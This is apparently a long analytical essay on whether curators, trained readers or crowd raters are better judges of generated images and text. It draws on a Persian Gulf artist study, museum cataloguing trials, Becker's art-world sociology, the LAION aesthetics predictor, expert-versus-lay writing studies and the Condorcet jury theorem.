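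Knowledge of the period can also reverse a rater's judgment of an image. In an interview published by Stanford University (2025), the artist Morehshin Allahyari explains that viewers of Qajar portraits often cannot tell women from men, and that people of the time admired women with moustaches or joined eyebrows. When she tried to get a model to recreate such portraits, it could not produce material from the period at all, though newer programs do somewhat better. If a model did produce a faithful portrait of a Qajar beauty, many crowd raters would presumably report her moustache as a mistake.

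The talks with Artist-3 led to a proposal for a decentralised library of images, run like Wikipedia, in which people could add what was missing and correct what was wrong. But the art historian was uneasy about gathering more data so that AI could represent Iran better, and said that "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets". Artist-1 responded by imagining decentralised archives that only certain people could use and whose contents would not be shared further. The art historian liked the idea of keeping such material from the institutions that had marginalised the people in it. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) also warns that openness is not a simple solution, and advises AI researchers to ask whose knowledge they are representing and whether they have permission to use it.

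A rating scale can't record the art historian's objection, because someone could give a picture five out of five for accuracy and still wish the company had never acquired the means to make it. Training in art history may make a person more likely to think of this, since the discipline has its own history of collecting other people's things. But that training doesn't obviously give the historian a better claim than other people with ties to Iran to decide what should stay secret.

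### Slogans that spelled nothing

Artist-2 changed projects after two of the commentators described Persianness very differently in the first workshop. The curator spoke about an outsider's version, which the West had built from certain artefacts of a certain period. The art historian spoke about everyday life and everyday resistance in Iran. Artist-2 decided to combine the two by putting protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" into historical carpets and ceramics.

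Artist-2 was pleased that the graffiti looked like part of the weave and, on the ceramics, part of the painted pattern. But the writing communicated nothing, and the artist called it "gibberish". The curator said it recalled nineteenth-century orientalist paintings, in which European artists depicting the Middle East would go "squiggle, squiggle, squiggle" when they came to a carpet.

The group knew that generators of the time garbled text in every language, which explains the fault without any particular disregard for Persian. But fake script on a carpet still reduces Persian writing to decoration for people who can't read it. The curator's comparison with paintings gives an evaluator a reason to rank this failure as more serious than a misspelt English shop sign. The comparison is loose, though, because Qadri and colleagues also connect the curator's remark with imitation script in Byzantine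 and Renaissance art, centuries before those paintings, and do not discuss whether the imitations meant the same thing in each period.

The comparison also led Artist-2 to suggest that if the generator was continuing an old pattern, one could work with the fault and turn it against itself, which would still be a political act. A developer would want to fix the script, and a pooled score would count it only as a defect, but an artist might use it as it is.

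The observations in the study differ a good deal in the knowledge they required:

| Observation | Who made it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| The slogans spell nothing | Artist-2 | Reading Persian |
| The graffiti looks woven into the carpet | Artist-2 | A careful look |
| The fake script resembles orientalist painting | Curator | Art history |
| Social media leaves some Iranian women out | Curator and Artist-3 | Some knowledge of Iranian society, helped by experience with collections |
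| Iran may be better off keeping some secrets | Art historian | A view about data and power, which non-specialists can hold |

Only the point in the third row clearly required a specialist. The artist could see the gibberish without a commentator's help. Specialists may well have been quicker to raise the last two points, but a thoughtful Iranian with no connection to museums could have raised them too. The architectural historian also worried that AI could flatten culture and narrow what people imagine. A crowd might be more useful than a specialist for detecting that narrowing, because it is visible across thousands of pictures but hardly at all in one.

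The gibberish dates from 2024, and image generators have improved much since then. *Persian Pixel* (2026), which presents a dataset for training software to read Persian, explains part of the difficulty. Persian letters join up and change shape depending on their neighbours, small marks have to sit in the right place, and a line that mixes Persian with English runs in both directions. Software that places the letters one at a time produces disconnected, misshapen text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), an April survey, still ranks writing text as the weakest skill of nearly all the models that researchers had tested. It names four benchmarks that together cover the practical range of the task, but none of them tests Persian. It is therefore unclear whether the current leading models write legible Persian, though someone who reads the language could probably get a fair idea in an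 afternoon.

### Six people and no score

The study has no comparison group, since nobody showed the carpets to crowd raters and every artist worked with commentators. The only evidence that the commentators changed anything is the order of events and what the participants said. That evidence is fairly good for Artist-2, because the team can trace the new project to two particular remarks. It is less clear that the remarks had to come from specialists, because the art historian's half of the idea concerned daily life in Iran, which millions of people know at first hand.

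Six people from the researchers' own professional networks can't represent the art worlds of the region, and the commentators worked at American universities and a British museum. The team deliberately included some co-authors as participants, to demonstrate the value of expertise from several disciplines, but this meant that people who helped create the dialogues also helped judge whether the dialogues were worthwhile. As is often the case with gatekeepers, an observer also can't easily tell whether an artist took up the curator's suggestion for its merits or because of the curator's position.

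The study produced no scores either. Qadri and colleagues intended it as a qualitative method, not a way to rank generators. A company that wanted to use it to check whether this year's model depicts Iran better than last year's would have to convene a similar group again and find some way to compare the conversations.

The method calls for archivists, but the team describes none of the three commentators as one. Archivists seem to be missing from AI development more generally. For *How can we improve the diversity of archival collections with AI?* (2025), Jaillant, Mitchell and colleagues interviewed 20 archivists, curators and other experts in Europe and the United States, and found little collaboration between them and AI developers. The same article cites a 2015 survey in which 97.7% of British archive workers identified as white. Most of these archivists could say a lot about how a collection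 came to exist, but an archivist chosen at random would be unlikely to know much about Qajar Iran.

Qadri and colleagues promised a full paper with the participants' recommendations, and it appears to be *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds*, from the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. That paper uses the same region and the same method. Mirowski and Qadri (2025), in *Dialogues Between Technologists and the Art Worlds*, cite the two papers together for a single project, and list only the three Google researchers as authors of the later one. The later paper says the experiment and dialogue lasted eight weeks. It reports that local art worlds can adapt AI tools to their own needs, devise "hacks" to get culturally specific results, and imagine other directions for the technology. These findings are more about what people can do with generators than about who judges them best, so the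 comparison with a crowd is still missing.

### Artists and writers without curators

Artists can find cultural faults in generated images without curators' help. de Groote and Riccio (2026) asked ten artists to depict complex identities with Stable Diffusion 3 while thinking aloud, and interviewed them afterwards. The artists found persistent stereotypes, hyper-sexualised figures, a glossy commercial perfection and a default to white, Western people. Curators would presumably have noticed these things too.

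Writers and performers have also judged text generators. Mirowski and Qadri describe a study in which playwrights and screenwriters tried Dramatron, a script-writing tool, and found its output derivative but were interested in using it to build fictional worlds. In focus groups at the Edinburgh Fringe, comedians found that language models could mishandle sensitive material about the comedians' own identities. Mirowski and Qadri consider this earlier work limited by its focus on artists, and present the Persian Gulf project as a way to broaden that focus.

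Sometimes participants respond to a poor generator by helping to build another. The Digital Humanities Institute's *AIAI* project brought Indigenous artists, writers, teachers and community leaders from South America together with researchers and artist-technologists in Britain and Ireland. They started with Midjourney in 2023, and in early 2024 the project began designing its own image tool, based on Stable Diffusion. Artist-3 did something similar on a smaller scale, making three models from chosen sources.

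### Museum and archive staff check the catalogue

Museums and archives have begun to use language models to draft catalogue entries. Checking these drafts is closer to a curator's or archivist's daily work than discussing generated art is, and the errors are easier to count.

Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to describe 100 objects. Te Papa's *Gen AI collection descriptions* (2025) reports that this took 15 minutes and cost NZ$1.25. Staff then spent about two minutes assessing and correcting each description, more than three hours in total. Every description needed some editing. For 80% of them, the changes were small, such as cutting the padded claim that a worn pattern book had an "aura of history". The other 20% contained false information or details that staff had to verify. On a packet of copper sulphate, the model misread the partly hidden inscription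 "Scientific and Chem." as "Scientific and Clear". The museum began giving the model inscriptions that people had already verified.

Wise, Fenlon and colleagues (2026), in *'Appears to be about'*, tested ChatGPT-4o by having it write records for 140 items from the volunteer-run archive of 4-H, an American youth organisation. They used informal prompts, as volunteers without AI training might. Five members of the team checked the records field by field (title, creator, date and so on), and a second person reviewed 40 of the records. About 70% of the fields were accurate, so an average record of 14 fields had about four wrong.

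Some of these errors were obvious and others were hidden. ChatGPT mistook a scan of a VHS tape for a brochure and turned the production company named on its cover into a person called Arthur Young, whom it listed as the brochure's creator. It assigned documents to plausible collections that did not exist, and dated old items by the year someone had scanned them. In one case it invented an entire transcription and then wrote a catalogue record that accurately matched it. A checker who compared the record with the transcription would have passed it, and could have found the error only by consulting the original document.

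*ArchiveGPT* (Abele, Anders and colleagues, 2025) screened AI descriptions more strictly before specialists saw them. A model called InternVL2 wrote three descriptions of each of 40 mounted photographs from a German archaeological archive. A non-expert picked the best description of each, making sure it had no typing errors or mistakes that a lay person could detect. After translation into German and a check by an expert, these 40 descriptions were combined with 40 written by specialists. Archive and archaeology experts and lay people then judged all 80 for accuracy and usefulness, and did better than chance at guessing which ones came from AI. Misread text and invented details still lowered the perceived quality of the AI descriptions, so the lay screening had not been enough. The experts were also less willing than the lay people to adopt such tools, and were more concerned about their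 responsibility for preserving the collection than about technical performance.

The models in all three tests are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones. The tests are more useful for showing how people caught the mistakes. Most adults over thirty would recognise a VHS tape, but rejecting an imaginary collection takes knowledge of what the archive holds, and correcting the copper sulphate label took a better photograph or the museum's database. Much of the staff's advantage came from having the records and regularly consulting them, rather than from skill at judging images by sight.

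Lay raters can check a model's answers against museum records, but they may not notice when the records are wrong. *Pothen* (2026) tested whether AI models can identify where cultural objects come from. Annotators with no specialist background in the traditions compared the models' answers with museum records and descriptions. The paper cautions that the resulting labels measure "agreement with the catalogue rather than cultural correctness", because museum records can be incomplete, outdated or uncertain. At Te Papa, staff who were checking AI descriptions found inconsistencies in the museum's own data and corrected them. A lay rater working from the uncorrected catalogue could have marked an accurate description as wrong.

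## Does the need for curators follow from Becker's account?

Qadri and colleagues took more from Becker than the idea of inviting a curator. If his view applies to generative AI, they wrote, then evaluation "must necessarily become 'social'" and involve people other than the artist. They don't spell out how to get from there to curators, but the reasoning seems to run roughly as follows:

1. A network of people produces a work's standing, that is, whether others treat it as art and how good they think it is.
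2. Generated pictures of cultures enter such networks.
3. An evaluation of a generator should anticipate the standing its pictures would get there.
4. Crowd raters are outside these networks, and curators are inside them.
5. Therefore, evaluation needs curators.

Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because artists, critics and dealers are also inside the networks and might judge just as well. For it to follow, someone would have to show that curators know things other insiders don't. The premises also have problems.

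### Which pictures acquire a standing

Becker held that standing comes from a network, but in *Aesthetics, Aestheticians, and Critics* (1980) he denied proposing "a sociological imperialism over theories of value". His claim concerned only what lets people act together, and their agreement doesn't make a picture accurate. The nineteenth-century painters who filled in their carpets with squiggles found buyers and exhibitors, so their pictures had standing even though the squiggles spelled nothing. An evaluator could predict standing perfectly and still miss a fault that any reader of Persian would catch.

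Whether generated pictures enter art worlds depends on who makes them and why. The artists in the Persian Gulf study had exhibited at places such as the Venice Biennale and the Centre Pompidou, so curators would probably see what they made next. Most generated pictures have no such prospects. According to *Unlimited Editions* (2025), an object becomes art by emerging from a system of gallerists, collectors and dealers, and otherwise remains "only an image". At fairs such as Art Basel and Frieze, dealers and acquisition curators negotiate what an early-career artist's work is worth.

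Becker's view was broader. He called the title of art "at once indispensable and unnecessary" to the people who make things. They need it to get grants and gallery space, but they can usually do the same work under another name and with another network's help. A generated picture of a carpet on a shop's website has a network that includes designers and shoppers, but museum curators have no say in it. So the premise is true of some pictures but not of many others.

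A picture's standing can also vary from one occasion to another. Kirchberg and Zembylas report that in later work Becker denied there was any such thing as "the work itself", and recognised only "the many occasions on which a work appears". A generated portrait of a Qajar woman might appear on a phone, in a school worksheet and in a gallery, and people might receive it differently each time. An evaluator trying to anticipate its standing therefore has to specify the occasion.

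### What an evaluation is for

Becker described how works acquire standing, but no description of art worlds can settle whether a company should try to predict that standing. A sociologist might show that restaurants succeed or fail depending on what critics write, but it wouldn't follow that health inspectors should be food critics, because inspectors have a different job. Likewise, a developer may want to know whether a picture follows the prompt, pleases users, gets the facts right or insults anyone. Each of these aims calls for its own judges, and someone who accepts everything Becker wrote can still choose any of these aims.

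Becker himself kept to this division. He thought it would be "an idle exercise" for sociologists to devise an aesthetic theory, because only theories that develop within an art world are likely to have much influence there. He would presumably have been equally reluctant to let sociologists decide what AI companies should test.

A good forecast of reception also reproduces the network's prejudices, which is a reason not to make reception the aim. In the early 1930s, an evaluator who perfectly predicted the jazz world's verdict would have rejected the electric guitar.

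Becker did take sides elsewhere. According to the encyclopaedia entry *hierarchy of credibility*, he argued in 1967 that people find those at the top of an organisation or society more credible than those at the bottom, and that it may be the sociologist's task to help the underdogs find a voice. This prescription doesn't single out curators, because whether experts on art are underdogs depends on whom they are compared with. An Iranian art historian may be an underdog compared with a large AI company, but the curator of a major museum is hardly an underdog compared with a village weaver.

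Bourdieu wanted sociology to be politically engaged and, as Kirchberg and Zembylas explain, thought the study of artistic classification should uncover exclusion and domination. Curators would be among the first people he investigated, so his work is not an obviously better source than Becker's for prescribing a role for them.

### Who is inside the network

The idea that crowd raters are outsiders is partly false on Becker's own terms. Qadri and colleagues, summarising his view, list suppliers and audiences in the network alongside critics and curators. Becker also described a range of ways art worlds choose who counts as an artist. At one extreme, a guild or academy requires a long apprenticeship and stops unlicensed people from practising. At the other, "the lay public that consumes the work" chooses, and anyone it accepts is an artist. Where the public decides, a large poll is about the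 best test an evaluator could run, and a curator's judgement counts no more than anyone else's.

Kirchberg and Zembylas explain Becker's account with an example closer to crowd rating, in which film-makers test a film on consumers or industry peers before releasing it. If the results are bad, the film may go back to the writer and director. An AI company does much the same thing when it shows pictures to raters before launching a model, so raters can belong to the network as a test audience.

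A defender could reply that these are often the wrong raters, since a casual rater in Canada isn't part of the audience for art about Iran. That is a fair objection to many crowds, but a company could address it by recruiting more suitable raters, without a curator.

The defender has a better reply, which is that crowd raters usually vote alone, while people in an art world take account of one another's opinions. Averaging private opinions doesn't produce the kind of agreement that Becker thought created value. Conversations between artists and commentators come closer. But the Persian Gulf workshops also fell short of an art world, because they included no dealers, collectors or ordinary visitors, all of whom help decide what becomes of a picture.

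Curators are inside the network, but their position there may also bias their judgment. Becker observed that when specialists take over part of the work, they tend to develop aesthetic, financial and career interests that differ from the artist's. Orchestral players, for example, may sabotage a new piece because its difficulty could make them sound bad. A curator who has spent thirty years studying hand-knotted carpets might have similar reasons to judge generated images of carpets harshly.

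A curator's self-interest is a defect if an evaluator asks whether a picture deserves to hang in a museum. It does less harm if the question is whether the picture will hang there, because the curator's interests affect the outcome.

### Whose curators?

Becker wrote about art worlds in the plural, and some have almost nothing to do with one another. The painter Edna Hibel had no major reputation among contemporary artists or collectors, but two of her admirers built a large collection of her work and inspired a museum in Palm Beach devoted entirely to her. The staff there and the staff of a leading museum of modern art all belong to an art world, but they would presumably disagree about a generated portrait in Hibel's style.

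To assess a picture of a Persian carpet, an evaluator could ask a curator of Islamic art in London, a gallery owner in Tehran, a carpet dealer or the head of a weaving workshop. The argument gives no reason to prefer any of them, and the choice could change the verdict. *AI Art Curation* (2023), which concerns the Helsinki Biennial, describes four decades of growing criticism of how people in the West treat objects from other cultures. They have too often seen these objects as primitive artefacts, and how museum curators frame the objects influences what the public sees in them. The curator in the Persian Gulf study was clearly aware of this history, but other curators may not be.

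### The people already in the rating pipeline

Becker's method applies to any event, including a picture receiving an average score of 3.8. Somebody wrote the prompt, somebody else wrote the instructions for the raters, the platform's staff recruited the raters, and an engineer chose the formula for the score. These people rely on conventions, such as the five-point scale and the side-by-side comparison. Some are gatekeepers, including the people who screen raters or retire prompts.

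*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces one such network around the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores how attractive an image is. The program comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that a German schoolteacher, Christoph Schuhmann, founded in 2021. LAION used it to pick about 1.2 billion images with English captions from a larger collection, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on those images. Other researchers use the program to grade generated pictures. It can therefore influence both what a generator learns from and how well the generator's pictures score. The program was built on human scores that came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

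Taylor and colleagues ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. They looked especially at images scoring 6.5 or more, which researchers commonly treat as high quality.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
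| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

A preference for Western art can't fully explain this, because Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the program may favour flat, figurative images, which would count against statues and pots. But the Islamic department also holds illustrated manuscript pages, so flatness probably doesn't fully explain it either.

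The team also tested 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopaedia of visual art. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who specialised in Paris street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or higher. Only one of Picasso's 762 did, and none of Andy Warhol's 107.

These scores predict very poorly what museums value. But in Becker's terms they do confer standing within their own network, because researchers act on them. Researchers fine-tune new generators on images that score above 6.5 and count such images when they evaluate a model. The cutoff is a fairly arbitrary convention, but it makes the kinds of pictures it filters out harder to make later. Photographers who liked the softer look of platinum printing paper faced a similar problem when the paper went off the market in 1937, and had to make their own or do without.

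Becker thought routine interaction made an art world, so this network, whose raters work through a website and may never meet, isn't quite one. But it already has intermediaries. The photographers who scored the training images did something like a critic's work, and AI developers commonly say they "curate" a dataset when they choose what goes into it. Since somebody will hold these positions anyway, the practical question is who should hold them.

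A specialist's position also affects how much they can contribute. A carpet scholar who joins a hundred raters has about one vote in a hundred. The same scholar could instead write instructions telling all the raters to reject nonsense script, or write prompts that ask for carpets in the first place.

### A narrower argument

Qadri and colleagues could accept most of these objections. Although they use a strong phrase about what evaluation must become, they call their method experimental and say they want to "expand the idea of who can evaluate generative AI" beyond AI researchers and separate communities of artists. The later paper, *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds*, describes Becker's concept as a "situated lens". To justify using a lens, researchers need to show that it helps them notice things, which is much easier than proving that nobody could notice them without it.

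Defenders can also draw on *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, in which Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue that people respond to generated output with the same kinds of aesthetic judgement they apply to art. People learn to interpret what hangs in a museum through methods that art history and criticism developed over time. If this is right, specialists understand the origins and limits of habits that raters apply without noticing. That makes specialists worth consulting, although people can use a habit well without knowing its history, as they do with the grammar of their own language. Hullman and colleagues also question whether current ways of interpreting art are sufficient for generated media. If they aren't, someone will have to work out new ones. Becker thought critics did this routinely, by revising an art world's standards to fit what artists were making.

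His account can support an argument with a more modest conclusion:

1. The evaluator wants to predict how a particular art world will receive a picture.
2. Its reception there depends on conventions that members share and on the decisions of gatekeepers.
3. People who know those conventions, or make those decisions, can predict the reception better than people who don't.
4. Therefore, the evaluator should consult a sample of such people.

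This version makes the aim explicit, so anyone with a different aim can set it aside. It also doesn't specify a profession. The evaluator would include curators to predict how a museum show will be received. Dealers and collectors would matter more for a sale, and a crowd is the right sample where the public decides. Archivists are a less obvious choice, because they often deal with works that others have already received. An evaluator interested in several art worlds should report each one's verdict separately, which would fit Taylor and colleagues' call for evaluations that describe different tastes instead of prescribing one.

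The claim that insiders predict better is plausible but needs testing. Becker reported that experienced members of an art world judge works reliably, except in marginal cases, especially styles that an art world is just beginning to accept. Generated art is probably such a case in many places, so curators' forecasts may be least reliable for the works developers most want forecasts about. A researcher could ask curators and a crowd to predict which of a hundred generated works galleries will show over the next two years, and then compare how many each group got right. Qadri and colleagues report no such test, and Becker's illustrative examples can't replace one.

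Even without that test, there is a good case that curators are useful for predicting how museums and galleries will respond. They know the conventions, and they make some of the decisions the evaluator wants to predict.

Curators may sometimes be necessary. Suppose a developer wants to know whether museums of Islamic art would exhibit work made with its generator. Past exhibitions would reveal little about such a new kind of work, and hardly anyone except those museums' curators could say how they would decide. But the developer needs the curators because they control what the museums exhibit. If somebody else took over that decision, the developer would have to ask that person instead.

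Becker's account doesn't support the claim that evaluation always needs curators. A developer doesn't need them just to check the spelling on a carpet, or to find out how a picture will be received in an art world where the public decides.

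## When do trained judges and lay raters disagree, and who is right?

Curators can improve on crowd ratings only when they disagree with the crowd and judge better. Researchers have compared trained and untrained judges most carefully on literary writing, where both groups can read the same passages of a few hundred words and choose between them.

### Trained and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage, both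 unlabelled, and chose the better written one or, with the author's original for comparison, the one closer in style. The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific. The two groups made 10,920 judgements, including those from a second round with fine-tuned models.

The researchers reported preferences as odds ratios, where a figure below 1 favours the human passages and a figure above 1 favours AI. These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Every pair has one passage of each kind, so if readers pick the AI passage a share p of the time, the ratio divides the odds of picking AI, p/(1 − p), by the odds of picking the human, (1 − p)/p:

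odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that readers picked AI in about 27% of pairs. The table gives both figures.

| Models and question | Trained readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
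| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

With prompted models, trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers split evenly on style and leaned towards the AI writing on quality. Trained readers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, compared with 0.10 and 0.08 for general readers.

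The trained readers were responding to something in the text. The researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote it. Trained readers tended to reject passages that Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written, and general readers did not. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this link. So training seems to make people sensitive to features that general readers either miss or don't mind. We can't tell which from the votes. The difference matters because someone who can't see that a carpet's script is nonsense lacks information, while someone who notices a cliché and enjoys the passage anyway just has different taste.

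Pay may explain some of the gap in agreement. Trained readers earned $75 or $100 for ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations, but the better-paid group may still have tried harder.

### What changed after fine-tuning

In the second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. This time, trained readers preferred the AI passages on both questions. They judged blind in both rounds and changed their preference when the writing changed, which is good evidence that their earlier verdict wasn't a prejudice against machines. Because that verdict was about three chatbots that are now old, "experts prefer human writing" can't be treated as a stable finding about expertise.

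General readers can apparently recognise a resemblance to an author's style when it is strong enough. They split almost evenly in the first round, but in the second they chose the fine-tuned model 80% of the time. That model had been trained on everything the author had published, so it could plausibly come closer to the author's style. However, the two rounds used different sets of authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the change.

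*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up study, used the same 28 writers and a lay panel of 131. For each pair of passages, it took the majority verdict of three trained judges and of five lay judges. With prompted models, the trained panel preferred the human passage on quality in 82.7% of pairs, and the lay panel in 44.0%. Fine-tuning the models reduced this gap from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The gap on style, which had been 19.3 points, almost disappeared.

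Chakrabarty and Dhillon's follow-up found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, while the larger analysis still found one, with general readers favouring AI by a wider margin. The larger analysis is more convincing because the follow-up compared only 90 verdicts from each group, too few to rule out a modest difference. The follow-up also used the same trained judges, so it isn't an independent replication.

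The judges also had to explain their choices. Lay judges often praised writing that "flows well" or was easier to follow. Trained judges wrote more, an average of 126 words against 79, and said more about the narrator's point of view, particular images and sentence construction. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for very long sentences, so this complaint would be mistaken as a judgment of how closely the passage matched his style, but it is a fair comment on whether the passage was pleasant to read. Many people say the same about Wallace himself.

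Which group was right depends on the question. If a publisher wants to know what most people will enjoy, general readers provide better evidence than trained ones, and their preference for AI writing isn't an error that training should correct. Trained readers have a stronger claim to being right about how closely a text matches an author's style, because the author's own writing provides a standard that doesn't depend on taste. Even on that question, nobody had an answer key that could show how often each group was right.

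Expert explanations need some caution too, because people can give sophisticated reasons for a choice they made on simpler grounds. One writer, after learning that they had chosen AI passages, admitted to having been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having passed over something more original.

### Comparisons on pictures

Many studies test whether people can tell generated pictures from human work, a question that at least has a known answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged 50 pictures, and the median participant got 60% right. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) gives some support to expertise, reporting that professional artists were right 75% of the time and did better than general users.

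More recent evidence is less favourable to training. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, showed 356 people six pairs of paintings, each with one by a human and an AI counterpart. Participants averaged 55% correct. Of three groups with different amounts of art education, only the group with some art background beat chance, so performance did not consistently improve with education.

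These results reveal little about who should judge cultural representation. A generator could make a faithful picture of a Persian carpet that everyone recognises as AI, or a convincing fake photograph of a carpet that no weaver would make. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, found that professional artists could use a generator to copy images more accurately than lay people could, but that doesn't show that artists are better at judging what other people generate.

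*Dual-pathway processing of AI-generated Chinese ink painting* (Qin, Chai and Zhong, 2026) compared 60 people with at least four years of training in ink painting with 60 people with no formal art education. Everyone rated 20 traditional paintings, 20 AI images and 20 digital paintings by human artists, without being told which was which. The two groups gave the AI images almost identical scores for expressiveness, about 65 out of 100. They differed more on cultural authenticity, meaning how genuinely connected to the tradition a work felt. Trained painters gave the AI images an average of 39, compared with 50 from lay viewers.

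Both groups had scored the traditional paintings at about 77, so lay viewers also noticed that the AI images fitted the tradition less well, but trained painters judged the gap to be larger. The groups did not differ significantly on the digital paintings by human artists, which suggests that the painters were reacting to something in the AI images, not to unfamiliar media. But Qin and colleagues had no independent measure of authenticity, so the painters' lower scores could reflect either better perception or a stricter standard. The differences between types of picture were also unusually large and uniform for research on taste, so the result needs replication. The team had also excluded pictures with prominent inscriptions or seals, where specialist knowledge might have shown most clearly.

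The nearest comparison on a cultural question with a right answer comes from *TangPoetryBench* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which had image generators illustrate 320 poems from China's Tang dynasty. Judges saw each picture with four poems and tried to pick the one it illustrated, so guessing would score 25%. Five experts were right 82.7% of the time and crowd workers 75.0%.

The experts had a modest advantage. The comparison may understate it, because the researchers screened out workers with low accuracy and gave judges modern-Chinese paraphrases of the poems, which presumably helped the crowd more than the experts. However, the experts were native speakers with at least a master's degree who had helped design the scoring. They were not curators or specialists in painting. Choosing the right poem for a picture also differs from judging whether the picture depicts the poem well, and Hu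 and colleagues found that the two scores were only weakly related.

### When a majority is wiser than its members

Crowd scoring pools many judgements, so comparing one expert with one lay rater is somewhat unfair to the crowd. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority does better than the individuals in it. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote independently and that each is right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is

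P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding the terms from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is above one half, the majority is more reliable than one voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less reliable than one voter and gets worse as the group grows.

| Each rater is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
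|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | About 75% | About 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | About 25% | About 2% |

The bottom row covers raters who all know little about a culture. In the earlier carpet example, all the Persian readers rejected the handsome carpet with nonsense script, but only 30% of the others did. If Persian readers make up 5% of the crowd, a randomly chosen rater has a 33.5% chance of picking the carpet with the real verse. The majority of 11 such raters is right only about 12% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that chance further while making the score more stable.

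Raters with a good average score across many pictures can still be mostly wrong about some of them, because the theorem applies to each question separately. Huang and colleagues' participants did slightly better than chance overall, but on two of the six pairs, 60.1% and 67.4% of them mistook the human painting for the AI one. A larger crowd of similar people would have made the same two mistakes.

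Raters also have to make their mistakes independently. In the online art test, Chen and colleagues found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between people and pictures. If many people liked the same AI picture, this tendency would push their errors in the same direction. Crowd raters who all learned about Persia from the same films may also make the same mistakes, even though they usually can't see one another's votes.

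Crowds sometimes match professionals. In *Wisdom or Madness?* (2016), Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda compared how a panel of experts and the public on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter judged proposals for theatre projects. The two groups largely agreed about what to fund. Where they disagreed, the crowd was usually more willing to fund the project, and projects that only the crowd backed did no worse than those the experts also liked. In *Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen and colleagues asked Americans to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles from the headline and opening sentences. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched those of three professional fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another.

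The conditions help explain these strong results for crowds. People who back plays are part of the audience for plays, so their willingness to pay is direct evidence of demand. Americans know a fair amount about American news, and balancing the groups politically cancels out some of their biases. People who can't read Persian have no equivalent knowledge to pool.

Pooling crowd workers' answers may work for the Tang poems. If three workers each had a 75% chance of picking the right poem and made their mistakes independently, at least two of them would be right about 84% of the time, slightly more often than one expert. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because an unclear picture misleads everyone. But where a crowd has most of the relevant knowledge, adding a few raters may be cheaper than hiring a specialist.

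Developers can also try to give raters the knowledge they lack. A note that the border should contain a legible verse, with the correct text beside it, might move many raters from the bottom row of the table to the top. People who know the objects can provide more detailed guidance. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues held workshops where community members helped design scoring rubrics for objects such as the racing snake boats of Kerala, in India. Such guidance will presumably help less with standards that are hard to put into words.

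### What agreement among experts shows

The trained readers' high kappa doesn't by itself show that they were right. Competent judges should tend to agree when one passage really is better, but people who learned the same standards from the same teachers will also agree, even if those standards are poor.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the favourite advice of creative-writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Judges trained in the same period might have agreed closely with each other but disagreed with judges trained in the other. In the follow-up interviews, one writer said that a creative-writing degree pushes students to write in a "very specific and sort of odd way". Another compared the programmes' homogenising influence with AI's. Since the trained judges came from the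 same group as the human authors, they may have recognised and rewarded their own conventions.

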